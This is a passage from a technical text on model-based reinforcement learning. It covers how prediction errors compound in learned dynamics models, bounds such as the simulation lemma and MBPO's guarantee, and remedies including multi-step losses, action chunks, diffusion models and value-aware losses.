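The bound grows exponentially only if K is greater than 1, although people often describe compounding error as exponential growth. Venkatraman and colleagues explicitly assume K > 1 for their exponential bound, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise links rapid growth to dynamics that are not contractive, which means they do not pull nearby states together.

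Even when K exceeds 1, this bound gives the largest possible error, and the actual error may be much smaller. Asadi and colleagues show that the error can reach the bound. If the true dynamics multiply the state by K and the model does the same but adds Δ at each step, every new error points the same way and the total error equals the bound. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel. With K = 1 and independent errors of typical size 0.01, the typical error after 50 steps is about 0.07, compared with a bound of 0.5. A robot whose joint angles span a few radians also cannot have an error of 455, because the error can hardly grow further once a prediction is no closer to the truth than a random posture would be.

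K applies to a single step, so its size depends on how long a step lasts. Suppose a small lean of the hopper doubles every half second. At 125 steps per second, K is only about 1.011. The bound is 0.105 after 10 steps, barely more than under linear growth, but it is over 900 after the 625 steps that lead to the late landing in the previous section's example.

Asadi and colleagues prove the bound twice, once with the environment's Lipschitz constant and once with the model's, so the smaller of the two applies. The second proof uses f̂(s, a), the model's prediction from the true state, as an intermediate point, so it needs the one-step error only at true states, where researchers can measure it. The model's Lipschitz constant, K, accounts for any strange behaviour at unfamiliar states. A model that is accurate on real data and not too sensitive to small changes in its input will also be accurate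 several steps ahead.

The theorem and most measurements of compounding error fix the actions in advance. In an MBPO rollout, however, the actor responds to the predicted state, which changes how errors grow. Suppose the state is a single number with dynamics s′ = 1.2s + a. Under a fixed sequence of actions, each step multiplies an error by 1.2. If the policy is a = −0.4s, the dynamics become s′ = 0.8s and errors shrink. A policy that keeps the hopper balanced should therefore make its own rollouts easier to predict, while an erratic policy may make them harder to predict.

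### What happens in measured systems

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how error grows in systems whose stability they could set. The state had three numbers and followed the rule

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \omega_t,$$

where ω is a small random disturbance. The matrix A had the same number ρ in every diagonal position, zeros below the diagonal and random numbers above it. This makes ρ the system's only eigenvalue, the factor that governs how a disturbance changes in the long run. If the size of ρ is below 1, disturbances eventually die out, and if it is above 1, they keep growing. For each value of ρ, the researchers trained neural networks on one set of 100 trajectories and tested them on another 100. They scaled the errors so that a mean squared error of 1 corresponds to an average error of about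 100%.

In the stable systems, the error rose briefly and then levelled off. Values of ρ below 0.25 all gave similar results. As ρ approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot the errors.

These results are milder than Asadi and colleagues' bound would suggest, because a stable system can still stretch errors for a few steps. Take a smaller version of such a system, with two numbers in its state and

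$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalue is 0.5, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But if we measure the error by whichever of the two numbers is further off, one step can multiply it by 1.5. With K = 1.5 and Δ = 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is over 12 million, while the actual error can never exceed 0.06. The bound assumes that the error grows by the largest possible factor at every step, but here any growth is brief and the error then shrinks.

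Lambert and colleagues also varied other features of the linear systems. More random disturbance made the predictions worse overall but did not make them diverge faster. Raising the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on how fast error grew, as long as the researchers limited the size of the entries in A. Without that limit, error grew rapidly because each variable was then a sum of many others and the system amplified disturbances more. This suggests that a large state does not by itself make a complicated robot hard to predict.

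The researchers then compared several types of model on three simulated robots: a cart that balances a pole, a "reacher" arm that reaches for a target, and a quadrotor. The size and shape of the error varied widely between robots. Neither probabilistic ensembles nor single deterministic networks were consistently better across the robots, and the same was true of predicting the whole next state versus predicting the change. An angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 as a joint completes a turn, and replacing each of the reacher's angles with its sine and cosine, which have no such jump, made the predictions clearly more accurate. In data from a real 27-gram quadrotor, models trained on records from a lower control frequency were more accurate over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time.

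Lambert and colleagues conclude that the dynamics of the system often matter much more than the type of model or the details of training. The linear experiments are weaker support for this than they may appear. The researchers drew a new matrix B for every trajectory, so no model could learn what the actions would do, and setting the effect of the actions to zero reduced the error by a factor of about 100. Much of the error in the main comparison was therefore unavoidable, which would make all the models look alike. A baseline that always predicted a state of zero did about as well there as the neural networks. The robot experiments don't have this problem, and they also showed large differences between systems.

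Lambert and colleagues report that in most cases the same baseline's predictions were already useless for control by the time the error stopped growing.

### Training the model on its own predictions

If errors arise because the model sees unfamiliar inputs, one remedy is to put such inputs in the training data. Venkatraman and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Data as Demonstrator:

1. Fit the model to the recorded transitions in the usual way.
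2. Start at the first state of each recorded trajectory and run the model forward to the end, which gives a predicted state for every recorded one.
3. Pair each predicted state with the true state one step later, and add these pairs to the training data.
4. Refit the model on everything collected so far and repeat. At the end, keep the version that predicts a separate set of validation trajectories best.

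In the hopper example, the new data would teach the model that a torso 2 millimetres too low at this point leads to the correct height at the next step. The model learns to bring its predictions back towards the recorded trajectory, so its errors shrink instead of accumulating. This requires no new real data, because the recordings already contain the correct next states.

Venkatraman and colleagues applied this to a linear model of a toy slot car, using recordings of a real car on a track. The ordinary method produced a model whose largest eigenvalue was 1.0122, which multiplies an error by about 38 over 300 steps. The extra training lowered the eigenvalue to 0.9986. At 50 steps the two models were almost equally accurate, with errors of 0.0125 and 0.0120, but at 300 steps the extra training reduced the error from 0.541 to 0.029. The training method mattered a great deal here because the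 instability was in the model. On a second recording the benefit was much smaller, and at some rollout lengths the ordinary model was better.

*Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) introduced the algorithm and showed that it also improved predictions of video textures. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended it to systems that respond to actions and used the resulting models to control simulated and physical robots.

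Talvitie studied the same idea inside a planning agent. The algorithm runs the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and trains the model to predict the game's next image from the model's own faulty image. In Shooter with moving bullseyes, the agent learned a good policy this way, whereas standard training failed completely. When the bullseyes stood still, a perfect model was possible, and standard training did better because the faulty images only added noise to the training data.

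Talvitie also identified two serious problems with the method. One is that it can mislead the model if the environment is random. Imagine that the first step of an episode is a coin flip, after which the coin stays as it landed. A perfect model also flips a coin, so when the environment gets heads, the model gets tails half the time. The model is then trained on a pair in which a coin showing tails turns into one showing heads, which never happens. This problem affects any method that improves a model by comparing its sampled rollouts with real ones.

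The other problem arises even without randomness. Late in a rollout, the predicted image may have lost its targets while the real one still has them. Training on that pair teaches the model that targets can appear out of nowhere. This causes larger errors in the next round of rollouts, which then supply even worse training pairs. In Talvitie's test with stationary bullseyes, performance collapsed as the training rollouts got longer, even though a perfect model was available. Training a separate model for each step of the rollout prevents any model from affecting its own training inputs, but a 15-step rollout then requires many more models. Keeping the training rollouts short avoids the extra models, but Talvitie had no guarantee for this approach and no principled way to choose the length.

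### Penalising errors several steps ahead

Another approach changes the loss instead of the data. Standard training penalises the error after one step, whereas a multi-step loss runs the model for T steps and penalises the error at each:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| \hat s_t - s_t \big\|^2, \qquad \hat s_t = \hat f_\theta(\hat s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \quad \hat s_0 = s_0$$

This matches how the agent will use the model. A small one-step error that grows quickly is now penalized more than a larger one that fades.

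The multi-step loss is harder to minimise than the one-step loss. Venkatraman and colleagues compare the two for a linear model without actions, in which each step multiplies the state by a matrix A. The one-step loss is then ordinary least squares, which has a closed-form solution. The multi-step loss contains powers of A up to the T-th, so it is not convex, and a gradient-based algorithm may stop at a poor solution.

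The gradients of a multi-step loss are also hard to work with. If the model multiplies the state by a single number A at each step, the prediction after 50 steps is A⁵⁰ times the starting state, and its derivative with respect to A is 50A⁴⁹ times the starting state. At A = 0.8, 50A⁴⁹ is about 0.0009, so changing A has almost no effect on the loss, but at A = 1.2 it is about 379,000, so even a tiny change has an enormous effect. A deep network has the same problem in many dimensions. Venkatraman and colleagues created new training pairs instead, partly because they knew of no formal guarantee for any method that minimised a multi-step loss directly.

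Model error is more manageable over short horizons. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, Song, Wang and Li (2026) train their model on three-step predictions in their main experiments and give later steps less weight. This helps over three steps, but it doesn't directly train the model to be accurate over 50.

### Limiting how sharply the model reacts

The bound depends on the smaller of the two Lipschitz constants, so lowering the model's constant can also tighten it. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix has a small constant if the weights are small, and a standard activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. Asadi and colleagues therefore capped the size of the weights during training.

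They tried this on two classic tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (15,000 recorded transitions) and swinging up a pendulum (10,000). On the cart task, they trained 20 models for each cap and kept the one with the median validation error. They then trained an actor-critic agent on fairly long rollouts from the model and tested its policy on the real task. An intermediate cap gave the best policies on both tasks.

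A very tight cap does harm because it stops the model from fitting the true dynamics. If the true dynamics multiply the state by 1.2 and the cap allows only 1, the one-step error is at least 0.2 times the state, however much data there is. The cap therefore lowers K but raises Δ. A model must react sharply when a foot hits the ground, so one cap for the whole network may be too tight at contact and too loose in mid-air. These experiments date from 2018 and used small tasks. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, is a milder constraint that has helped in very long rollouts.

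### Predicting several steps at once

Predicting several steps at once gives errors fewer chances to feed back into the model. A multi-step model takes the current state and a sequence of h actions, often called an *action chunk*, and directly predicts the state h steps later. With chunks of 10 actions, a 100-step rollout takes 10 predictions instead of 100. However, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that the dynamics over several steps can be much more complex than over one, so each prediction may have a larger error.

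The n-step bound shows when the trade is worthwhile. If the model's error over one chunk is Δₕ and n is a multiple of h, the error after n steps is at most

$$\Delta_h\,\big(1 + K^{h} + K^{2h} + \dots + K^{\,n-h}\big).$$

At K = 1, a 50-step rollout in chunks of 10 has an error bound of 5Δ₁₀, compared with 50Δ for the one-step model. The chunk model therefore has the smaller bound if its error over ten steps is less than ten times the one-step error. At K = 1.2, the threshold rises to about 26 times. In both cases, the threshold is the bound on the error from ten single-step predictions. The environment's dynamics can still amplify an error at the start of a chunk by a factor of up to Kʰ, because predicting the chunk directly removes only the new errors that would arise inside it.

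In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a simulated robot puzzle task. They trained models with chunks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions and compared their predictions with a recorded trajectory of 100 steps. The one-step model's error kept growing, and longer chunks reduced the error substantially.

Better prediction did not always mean better behaviour. When Park and colleagues trained agents with the same four chunk lengths, an intermediate length worked best. On their hardest task with cubes, the agent never succeeded without chunks, but chunks that were too long also reduced its success rate. The comparison changes the policy as well as the model, because the policy also chooses its actions in chunks. With chunks of 25, it has to commit to 25 actions before seeing what the first one did. *FlexiWorld* (2026) separates the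 two effects more cleanly by using one model that accepts chunks of different lengths. On two manipulation tasks, the researchers gave it the same expert actions in chunks of five or ten, and chunks of ten gave a lower average error at every distance they tested. They caution that this may not improve control, since an agent chooses its own actions, which may be unlike an expert's.

Song and colleagues train the policy by differentiating through a chunk model, on 19 tasks with a simulated humanoid whose actions each consist of 61 numbers. The error of a one-step model grew much faster along the rollout than that of the chunk models. Chunks of two and four steps gave the best results, and chunks of five were worse, so the useful length was shorter than the ten steps that Park and colleagues used. When they replaced the chunk model with a one-step model but kept the chunked policy, the score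 on a walking task dropped from 954 to 22. Song and colleagues attribute this mainly to unstable gradients, which pass through every prediction in the chain, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of compounding error alone. Their agent plans a whole chunk but carries out only the first action before choosing again.

That option is less helpful to an agent like MBPO, because its actor chooses each action in response to the latest state, while a chunk model needs all the actions before it predicts anything. Song and colleagues call combining a chunk model with a one-step policy ill-posed, so adopting chunks requires replacing both the actor and the model. If the model predicts only the end of each chunk, as Park and colleagues' does, a simulated rollout also supplies fewer transitions. An agent could instead train a separate model for each number of steps, but *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for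 Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this makes learning considerably harder than with a single model.

### Generating the whole trajectory

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, take the idea further. They learn to remove noise from data. To generate a trajectory, a diffusion model starts with random numbers in place of all the future states and removes the noise from them together over a series of passes. The tenth state doesn't depend on a finished prediction of the ninth, and the model can adjust both until they are consistent. It still makes errors, and distant states may be harder to predict than near ones, but no error has to pass through a chain of predictions.

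Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares a diffusion model of this kind with one-step models for training policies on recorded data. Agents that used the diffusion model performed 44% better, and those that used one-step models performed worse as rollouts got longer.

Generating a whole trajectory takes extra computation because it requires several passes through the network. The model also learns what tended to happen in the data, including the actions that people or earlier policies chose, but training a Dyna-style agent requires predictions of what would happen under its current actor. Researchers therefore steer generation towards trajectories with a desired property, a technique known as guidance. Strong guidance may produce trajectories that the data do not support, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar states.

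The gains have not carried over to every long task. Park and colleagues tested two diffusion planners on six simulated tasks, some of which take up to 3,000 steps, and neither planner succeeded more than 2% of the time on any task. Both planned with their models instead of training an actor-critic agent, so prediction error may not be the cause. Park and colleagues' own chunk-based agent reached 99% on the larger puzzle and 30% on the hardest cube task. But neither it nor any other agent with a learned model ever got a simulated humanoid through a giant maze, while the best model-free agent succeeded 82% of the time. They think the likely cause is contact with the ground, where the dynamics change abruptly and errors accumulate quickly even with chunks.

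## How far can a wrong model mislead the policy?

An error in a predicted state affects the agent only through reward. If the model puts the hopper's torso 2 millimetres too low in mid-air, the predicted reward barely changes. The same error at landing can make the model predict a fall instead of a safe hop, and the rollout then omits all the reward that should have followed. The bound on state error after n steps therefore doesn't determine how far off the predicted return can be.

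### From model error to lost return

The classic answer is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. By this lemma, if the model's predictions are nearly right in every state, a policy's return in the model will be close to its return in the environment. The largest possible gap grows in proportion to the model's error and roughly with the square of the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is about how many steps count towards the return. At γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps.

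For rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma is

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_p}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where V and V̂ are the policy's expected returns in the environment and in the model. The largest error in the predicted reward is ε_r. The largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next states is ε_p, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place.

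The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because a wrong next state can lose all the reward from that point on, up to 1/(1 − γ), and the model can put some probability on wrong states at each of the 1/(1 − γ) steps in the effective horizon. A reward error affects only its own step, so Luo and colleagues describe it as much less severe than error in the dynamics. With perfect rewards and ε_p = 0.01, the lemma allows a gap of 99, although the return cannot exceed 100.

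Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that part of this gap comes from the usual proof. The proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, so after 100 steps it has misplaced all of it, and after 200 steps twice as much as exists. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so about 37% is left after 100 steps. Adding up the possible losses gives

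$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_p)},$$

or about 49.7 in the example.

No proof can lower this figure without further assumptions, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose a hopper earns 1 per step while it stands and nothing once it has fallen. Its true chance of falling is 1% at each step, but the learned model puts that chance at zero. The value of standing is then 100 under the model and about 50.3 in reality, so a 1% error at each step roughly doubles the estimated return.

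The agent also has to choose between policies, and it chooses the one with the highest return in the model. The model may underestimate the best policy's return by 49.7 and overestimate the chosen policy's return by 49.7. As Lobel and Parr note, the chosen policy's true return can therefore fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the gap for a single policy, which in this example is nearly the whole return.

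### The guarantee behind MBPO

The lemma assumes that the model is accurate in every state, which nobody can check from data. Janner and colleagues measure the model's error only on the states where the data came from, and then add a charge for the policy having changed since. Their Theorem 4.1 is

$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \hat\eta[\pi] - \left[\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

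η[π] is the policy's true return, η̂[π] is its return in the model, and r_max is the largest possible reward. The bracketed term, C, is the largest gap the theorem allows between the two returns. If the agent improves its return in the model by at least C, the theorem is meant to guarantee that its true return improves too.

ε_m measures the model's error as the expected total variation distance between true and predicted outcomes on states that the data-collecting policy visits, at the time step where it is largest. The agent can estimate it from the model's loss on held-out data. ε_π measures policy drift as the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the current policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. Drift matters because a model can be very accurate on the postures of a hopper that shuffles forward but poor on the postures it reaches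 once training has taught it to leap.

Drift is counted twice because the proof uses the old policy's real return as an intermediate step between the new policy's real return and its return in the model. Comparing the two policies' real returns adds one drift term. Comparing the old policy's real return with the new policy's return in the model adds a second drift term plus the model's error.

Take a discount of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a model error of 0.01 and no drift:

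$$C = \frac{2 \times 0.99 \times 1 \times 0.01}{(0.01)^2} = 198.$$

Returns can only range from 0 to 100, so a policy that scores 100 in the model is guaranteed a real return of at least −98, which is uninformative. The model's error would have to be about 0.0005 to reduce the permitted gap to 10. Drift widens the permitted gap even faster. With a perfect model, a drift of 0.0025 already gives a gap of 100, and an MBPO agent updates its actor thousands of times between one model and the next.

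Some of the excess is avoidable. The figure of 198 is twice the simulation lemma's 99 because the proof doesn't use the fact that rewards can't be negative. The proof also lets the count of misplaced probability grow without limit, a flaw that Lobel and Parr removed from the lemma. Fan and Ramadge recover the 99 and replace the worst-case error terms with averages. But even the best possible bound leaves half the return uncertain. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is too pessimistic to justify using a model at all. They use a modified version, with measured error rates, to argue for short branched rollouts.

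### Total variation and deterministic systems

The example assumed a model error of 0.01, but in a robot simulator the error is likely to be 1. Fan and Ramadge point out that in a deterministic system, total variation distance reaches its maximum whenever the prediction is off at all, even by a tenth of a millimetre. At ε_m = 1, Theorem 4.1 allows a gap of up to 19,800.

A little randomness in the system reduces the total variation distance only slightly. Suppose the true height varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and the model gets the spread right but puts the average 4 millimetres too low. The distance is then 0.95. If the standard deviation were 10 millimetres, the same error would give 0.16. The same error therefore gives a larger distance when the system is more predictable.

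Fan and Ramadge point out that Janner and colleagues ran their experiments on deterministic tasks, so the theorem is almost irrelevant to the performance they measured. For deterministic systems, Fan and Ramadge switch to the Wasserstein distance.

### Separating dynamics error from reward error

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, also measure the model's error as a distance, and they give the learned reward function a term of its own. For deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy, their bound on the gap between real and simulated return is

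$$\big|J - \hat J\big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\;\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

Here ε_rew is the largest error in the predicted reward, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between the true and predicted next states. The three L's are Lipschitz constants, which limit how sharply the dynamics (L_f), the reward (L_r) and the policy (L_π) respond to changes in their inputs. With γ = 0.99, L_f = 0.6, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.5, a reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the gap, while a dynamics error of 0.01 adds at most 13.6. Reducing the dynamics error to 0.001 lowers its contribution to at most 1.4, but the total variation distance between the true and predicted next states would still be 1.

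Timor and colleagues use this split to work out how to divide a budget between the two kinds of data. The question hardly arises for the hopper, because each step supplies both a next state and a reward, but it does arise when people have to label the rewards.

The bound holds only if

$$\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1.$$

Errors must therefore shrink from step to step, after accounting for discounting and the policy's reactions, which is a strict requirement. If a policy sets a point mass's acceleration every 8 milliseconds, the mass's position and velocity barely change between steps, so L_f is about 1.004 and L_π must be below about 0.006. The policy would have to almost ignore the state. Much of this strictness comes from using one constant for the dynamics' response to both state and action, even though an action has little effect within 8 milliseconds. Fan and Ramadge use separate constants,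 and their version of the condition would allow L_π up to about 0.76. Neither version covers a foot striking the ground. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when their condition fails.

They tested the inequality on 525 configurations, each consisting of a small decision problem, a policy, and a model with known errors. In 150 synthetic configurations, the dynamics and rewards were built to meet the smoothness assumptions. The other 375 came from a standard family of control problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, which meets the assumptions only within a limited region. The bound held in every configuration, but in the median case it was about 29 times the actual gap on the linear–quadratic problems and about 286 times on the synthetic ones.

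Each benchmark also had a configuration where the gap was at least 99.9% of the bound, so the looseness isn't simply a weakness of the proof. Some errors do as much damage as the bound allows, but most do far less. The bound depends on the size of the error and the smoothness of the system, which don't determine whether the errors align with the policy's objective.

### Why optimisation finds the model's errors

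When a model is used only for prediction, there is no reason for its errors to favour any particular behaviour. Training a policy on the model changes this, because the policy moves towards whatever behaviour the model rates highly, including behaviour it overrates. This leads to *model exploitation*, in which the policy learns behaviour that earns high reward in the model only because the model is wrong.

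Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true return of 50, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will typically be about 66, so the model overestimates the return of the policy the agent picks by about 16, even though its errors average zero across all the policies. A larger search increases this error, and gradient-based training of a neural network is a very large search.

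The model's average accuracy on its data is therefore a poor guide to the return of a policy trained in it. Fan and Ramadge show that if the dynamics can amplify errors slightly, a small average error on real data ensures that the data-collecting policy's return in the model is not much lower than its real return. But the model could still overestimate the return, and training a policy tends to find errors of this kind.

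*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π earns more in the environment and π′ earns more in the model. Under this definition, nearly every wrong model is exploitable. If some small change to a policy's action probabilities raises its return in the environment and lowers it in the model, or the reverse, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. A model avoids this only if the two returns always rise and fall together, in which case it ranks all policies correctly. The other exception is a model or environment in which every policy earns the same. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't change the conclusion.

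The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and it counts reversals of any size. It also shows only that a misleading pair of policies exists, and an agent may never come across it. A more practical version considers only reversals larger than some tolerance, where one policy is better by more than that amount in the environment and the other is better by more than that amount in the model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation error of 0.01, ruling out reversals larger than 1 requires an effective horizon of at most 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, reversals of up to 49.7 are possible, the same figure as before, because the proof uses Lobel and Parr's bound.

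In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) repeatedly collected real data, fitted a neural network to it, and optimised a policy in the network. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, they collected 3,000 real steps per round and trained the policy in a single network. By the end of each round of policy training, the predicted return had risen while the real return had fallen.

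This resembles overfitting, and Kurutach and colleagues explain why the standard remedies are not enough. Regularisation and held-out data protect a model on new inputs similar to its training data, but policy training steers the agent towards different inputs, where data are scarce. Testing the policy from new starting states doesn't solve the problem either, because the test relies on the same model and so repeats its errors.

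Replacing the single network with an ensemble of 5, 10 or 20 steadily improved the learned policies, most noticeably on the harder HalfCheetah and Ant tasks. This fits the idea that policies exploit model errors, since an ensemble makes any one network's mistake harder to exploit. Averaging the networks' predictions worked less well than picking one network at random for each step. On HalfCheetah, performance with averaging declined later in training.

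Kurutach and colleagues compared rules for when to stop training the policy in each round. One rule used the real return, which an actual robot could measure only by taking more real steps. Surprisingly, this rule was not the best. They attribute the result to excessive caution, which led the agent to explore too little and left its model poorly trained. A policy that pursues rewards the model wrongly predicts will visit places where the model is wrong, and the real data it collects there can correct the model. An agent that keeps collecting data can therefore recover from some exploitation of model errors, though it will have some bad episodes in the process.

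In 2026, Frauenknecht and colleagues still described this problem as the typical result of inaccuracies in a learned model. Their remedy, like many others, relies on estimates of the model's uncertainty.

### False values from simulated states

A policy can also go wrong even when the model's rewards are all correct, because the critic bootstraps from its own estimate of the predicted state's value. If that state can never occur in the real environment, no real experience corrects the estimate.

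In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) call such numbers hallucinated values. They hypothesize that updating the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones hinders learning. They illustrate this with BorderWorld, a two-dimensional map surrounded by a border that the agent cannot enter. Moving west lowers the agent's x-coordinate by one almost everywhere, so a neural network will probably predict the same change beside the border and place the agent inside the border.

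Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, unvisited positions start with an optimistic value of 1, and the agent stands beside the border, six moves from a goal worth 1. The first step towards the goal is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The step into the border earns no reward, but its target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent prefers to walk into the wall, even though the model was wrong by only one cell in one prediction. Walking into the wall in the real environment may eventually correct the model, but it can't correct the value of the border position, because the agent never gets there.

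A rollout of several steps can make this better or worse. It may move further into impossible states, or it may continue from the border back onto the map, which allows training to revise the critic's value for the border position. One-step rollouts don't allow this because they never start from a simulated state. By this argument, an MBPO agent with k = 1 is still exposed to false values even though it has no compounding error, since nearly all its critic's training targets depend on the value of a simulated state.

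Aminmansour and colleagues propose running the model backwards, using a *predecessor model* that takes a real state and an action and predicts the previous state. The critic then updates the value of the simulated earlier state, using the predicted rewards between the two states and the value of the real state. If the simulated state is false, its value may be meaningless, but no real state's value is updated directly from it. In BorderWorld, this agent coped with an imperfect model while the earlier Dyna variants failed, and the same pattern appeared on three classic benchmarks.

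That supports the hypothesis, although BorderWorld was designed to produce the problem, and the new agent's multi-step updates may have helped it in other ways. Backward models also have their own difficulty, because their correct predictions change as the policy learns. What came before a state depends partly on which states the policy tends to visit, whereas what follows a state and an action depends only on the environment's dynamics. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting the model's training data with a fixed policy.

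### When a better fit does not give better control

All these failures involve a gap between how researchers train a model and what the agent needs from it. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this gap in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Researchers train the model to maximize the likelihood of the observed next states, hoping that this will also lead to high reward. In the paper's experiments, the likelihood of one-step predictions did not always correlate with performance on the control task. A model's overall accuracy can be higher or lower than its accuracy in the few states that decide the outcome. As a first remedy, Lambert, Amos and colleagues gave some transitions more weight in training. In 2026, Gammelli and colleagues still listed the mismatch among the main limitations of model-based methods.

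A small prediction error can cause a large value error when the hopper is close to falling. Suppose its torso will drop to 0.69 metres, which ends the episode, but the model predicts 0.71. The rollout continues, and the critic may value the predicted state at 200 when the correct value is zero. At a height of 1.25 metres, the same 2-centimetre error might change the value by 1. A squared-error loss penalises both errors equally.

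A *value-aware* loss tries to penalise the first mistake more. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed one in 2017. For a given state and action, it compares the average value of the next state under the true dynamics p with the average under the model p̂:

$$\ell(s,a) = \sup_{V \in \mathcal{V}} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat s' \sim \hat p}[V(\hat s')] \,\Big|^2.$$

The agent doesn't know the true value function, so the value-aware loss takes the worst case over a class 𝒱 of candidates. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. If every state has the same value, any model is good enough for planning, but training with a likelihood loss would still waste data on predicting every detail.

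They also proved that if 𝒱 contains every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most C, the loss equals C² times the squared Wasserstein distance. This makes the loss practical to compute but removes most of its dependence on value, because it takes the worst case over all smooth value functions instead of using the one that applies to this task. In a deterministic system, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the true and predicted states, so the loss becomes ordinary squared error again and the two hopper mistakes count equally.

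Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot picking up a block with a two-fingered gripper, where a small error in the block's predicted position may be harmless in one direction but cause a failed grasp in the other. The Wasserstein distance weights both errors equally unless the designer defines distance so that the critical direction counts for more. They add that the equivalence requires smooth rewards and dynamics, and that for a narrower class of value functions the Wasserstein distance is only an upper limit on the loss. The narrower class is more promising because it can reflect the task. But its members must resemble the true value function, and the agent's best estimate of that function is its critic, which may itself have learned from the faulty model.

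### Evidence against exploitation

A policy trained in a learned model doesn't always exploit the model's errors. Janner and colleagues looked for exploitation in MBPO by running a trained Hopper policy in both the simulator and the learned model. The cumulative rewards in the two were highly correlated. On their other tasks the models may have been less accurate, but returns tended to be lower in the model than in the simulator, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. Janner and colleagues suggest that short rollouts give the policy few opportunities to rely on the model's mistakes.

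The correlation is weak evidence. A hopping robot earns positive reward at nearly every step, so the running totals of two episodes will rise together even if the model is mediocre. The test also used only one policy, so it doesn't show whether the model would rank two policies correctly. The underestimation is more informative, and it has a plausible explanation. Balance is easier to lose than to gain by accident, so random errors in a long rollout will trip a competent hopper more often than they help it.

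*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a similar check for an agent that plans with a learned model. On a two-link pendulum swing-up task, the predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The suggested reasons are a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step, but a Dyna-style agent has only the short horizon.

These results don't contradict the Swimmer experiment. Kurutach and colleagues' agent trained in a single network over episodes of 200 steps, and continued until its predicted return stopped improving. MBPO uses several networks, starts its rollouts from real states and keeps them short. However, comparing a policy's returns in the model and the real environment can reveal only one of the ways a model misleads it. The return in the model is a sum of predicted rewards and doesn't include the critic's estimates. A critic that has learned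 false values from impossible states could lower both returns equally, so they would still agree.

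## How long should a simulated rollout be?

At a rollout length of 1, every simulated transition starts from a state the robot visited, so model errors cannot compound. But many of those states come from older policies. Suppose the buffer is full of short, shuffling hops and the actor has just learned to push off harder. One model step from a stored posture covers only the first 8 milliseconds of the harder push. A longer rollout can reach the higher flight and heavier landing that follow, which brings the training data closer to the states the current policy would visit.

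A longer rollout also makes training less dependent on the critic's guesses. When k is at least 2, some simulated transitions start from predicted states, so the critic can learn the values of those states from predicted rewards. Value expansion reduces this dependence further by putting several predicted rewards directly into the target.

Each extra step in a rollout adds new model error to the error from earlier steps. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), most methods use between 1 and 20 steps, including those that predict compressed states. The agent in that paper, which learns from a fixed dataset, instead continues each rollout until the estimated uncertainty is too high.

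### A bound that depends on the rollout length

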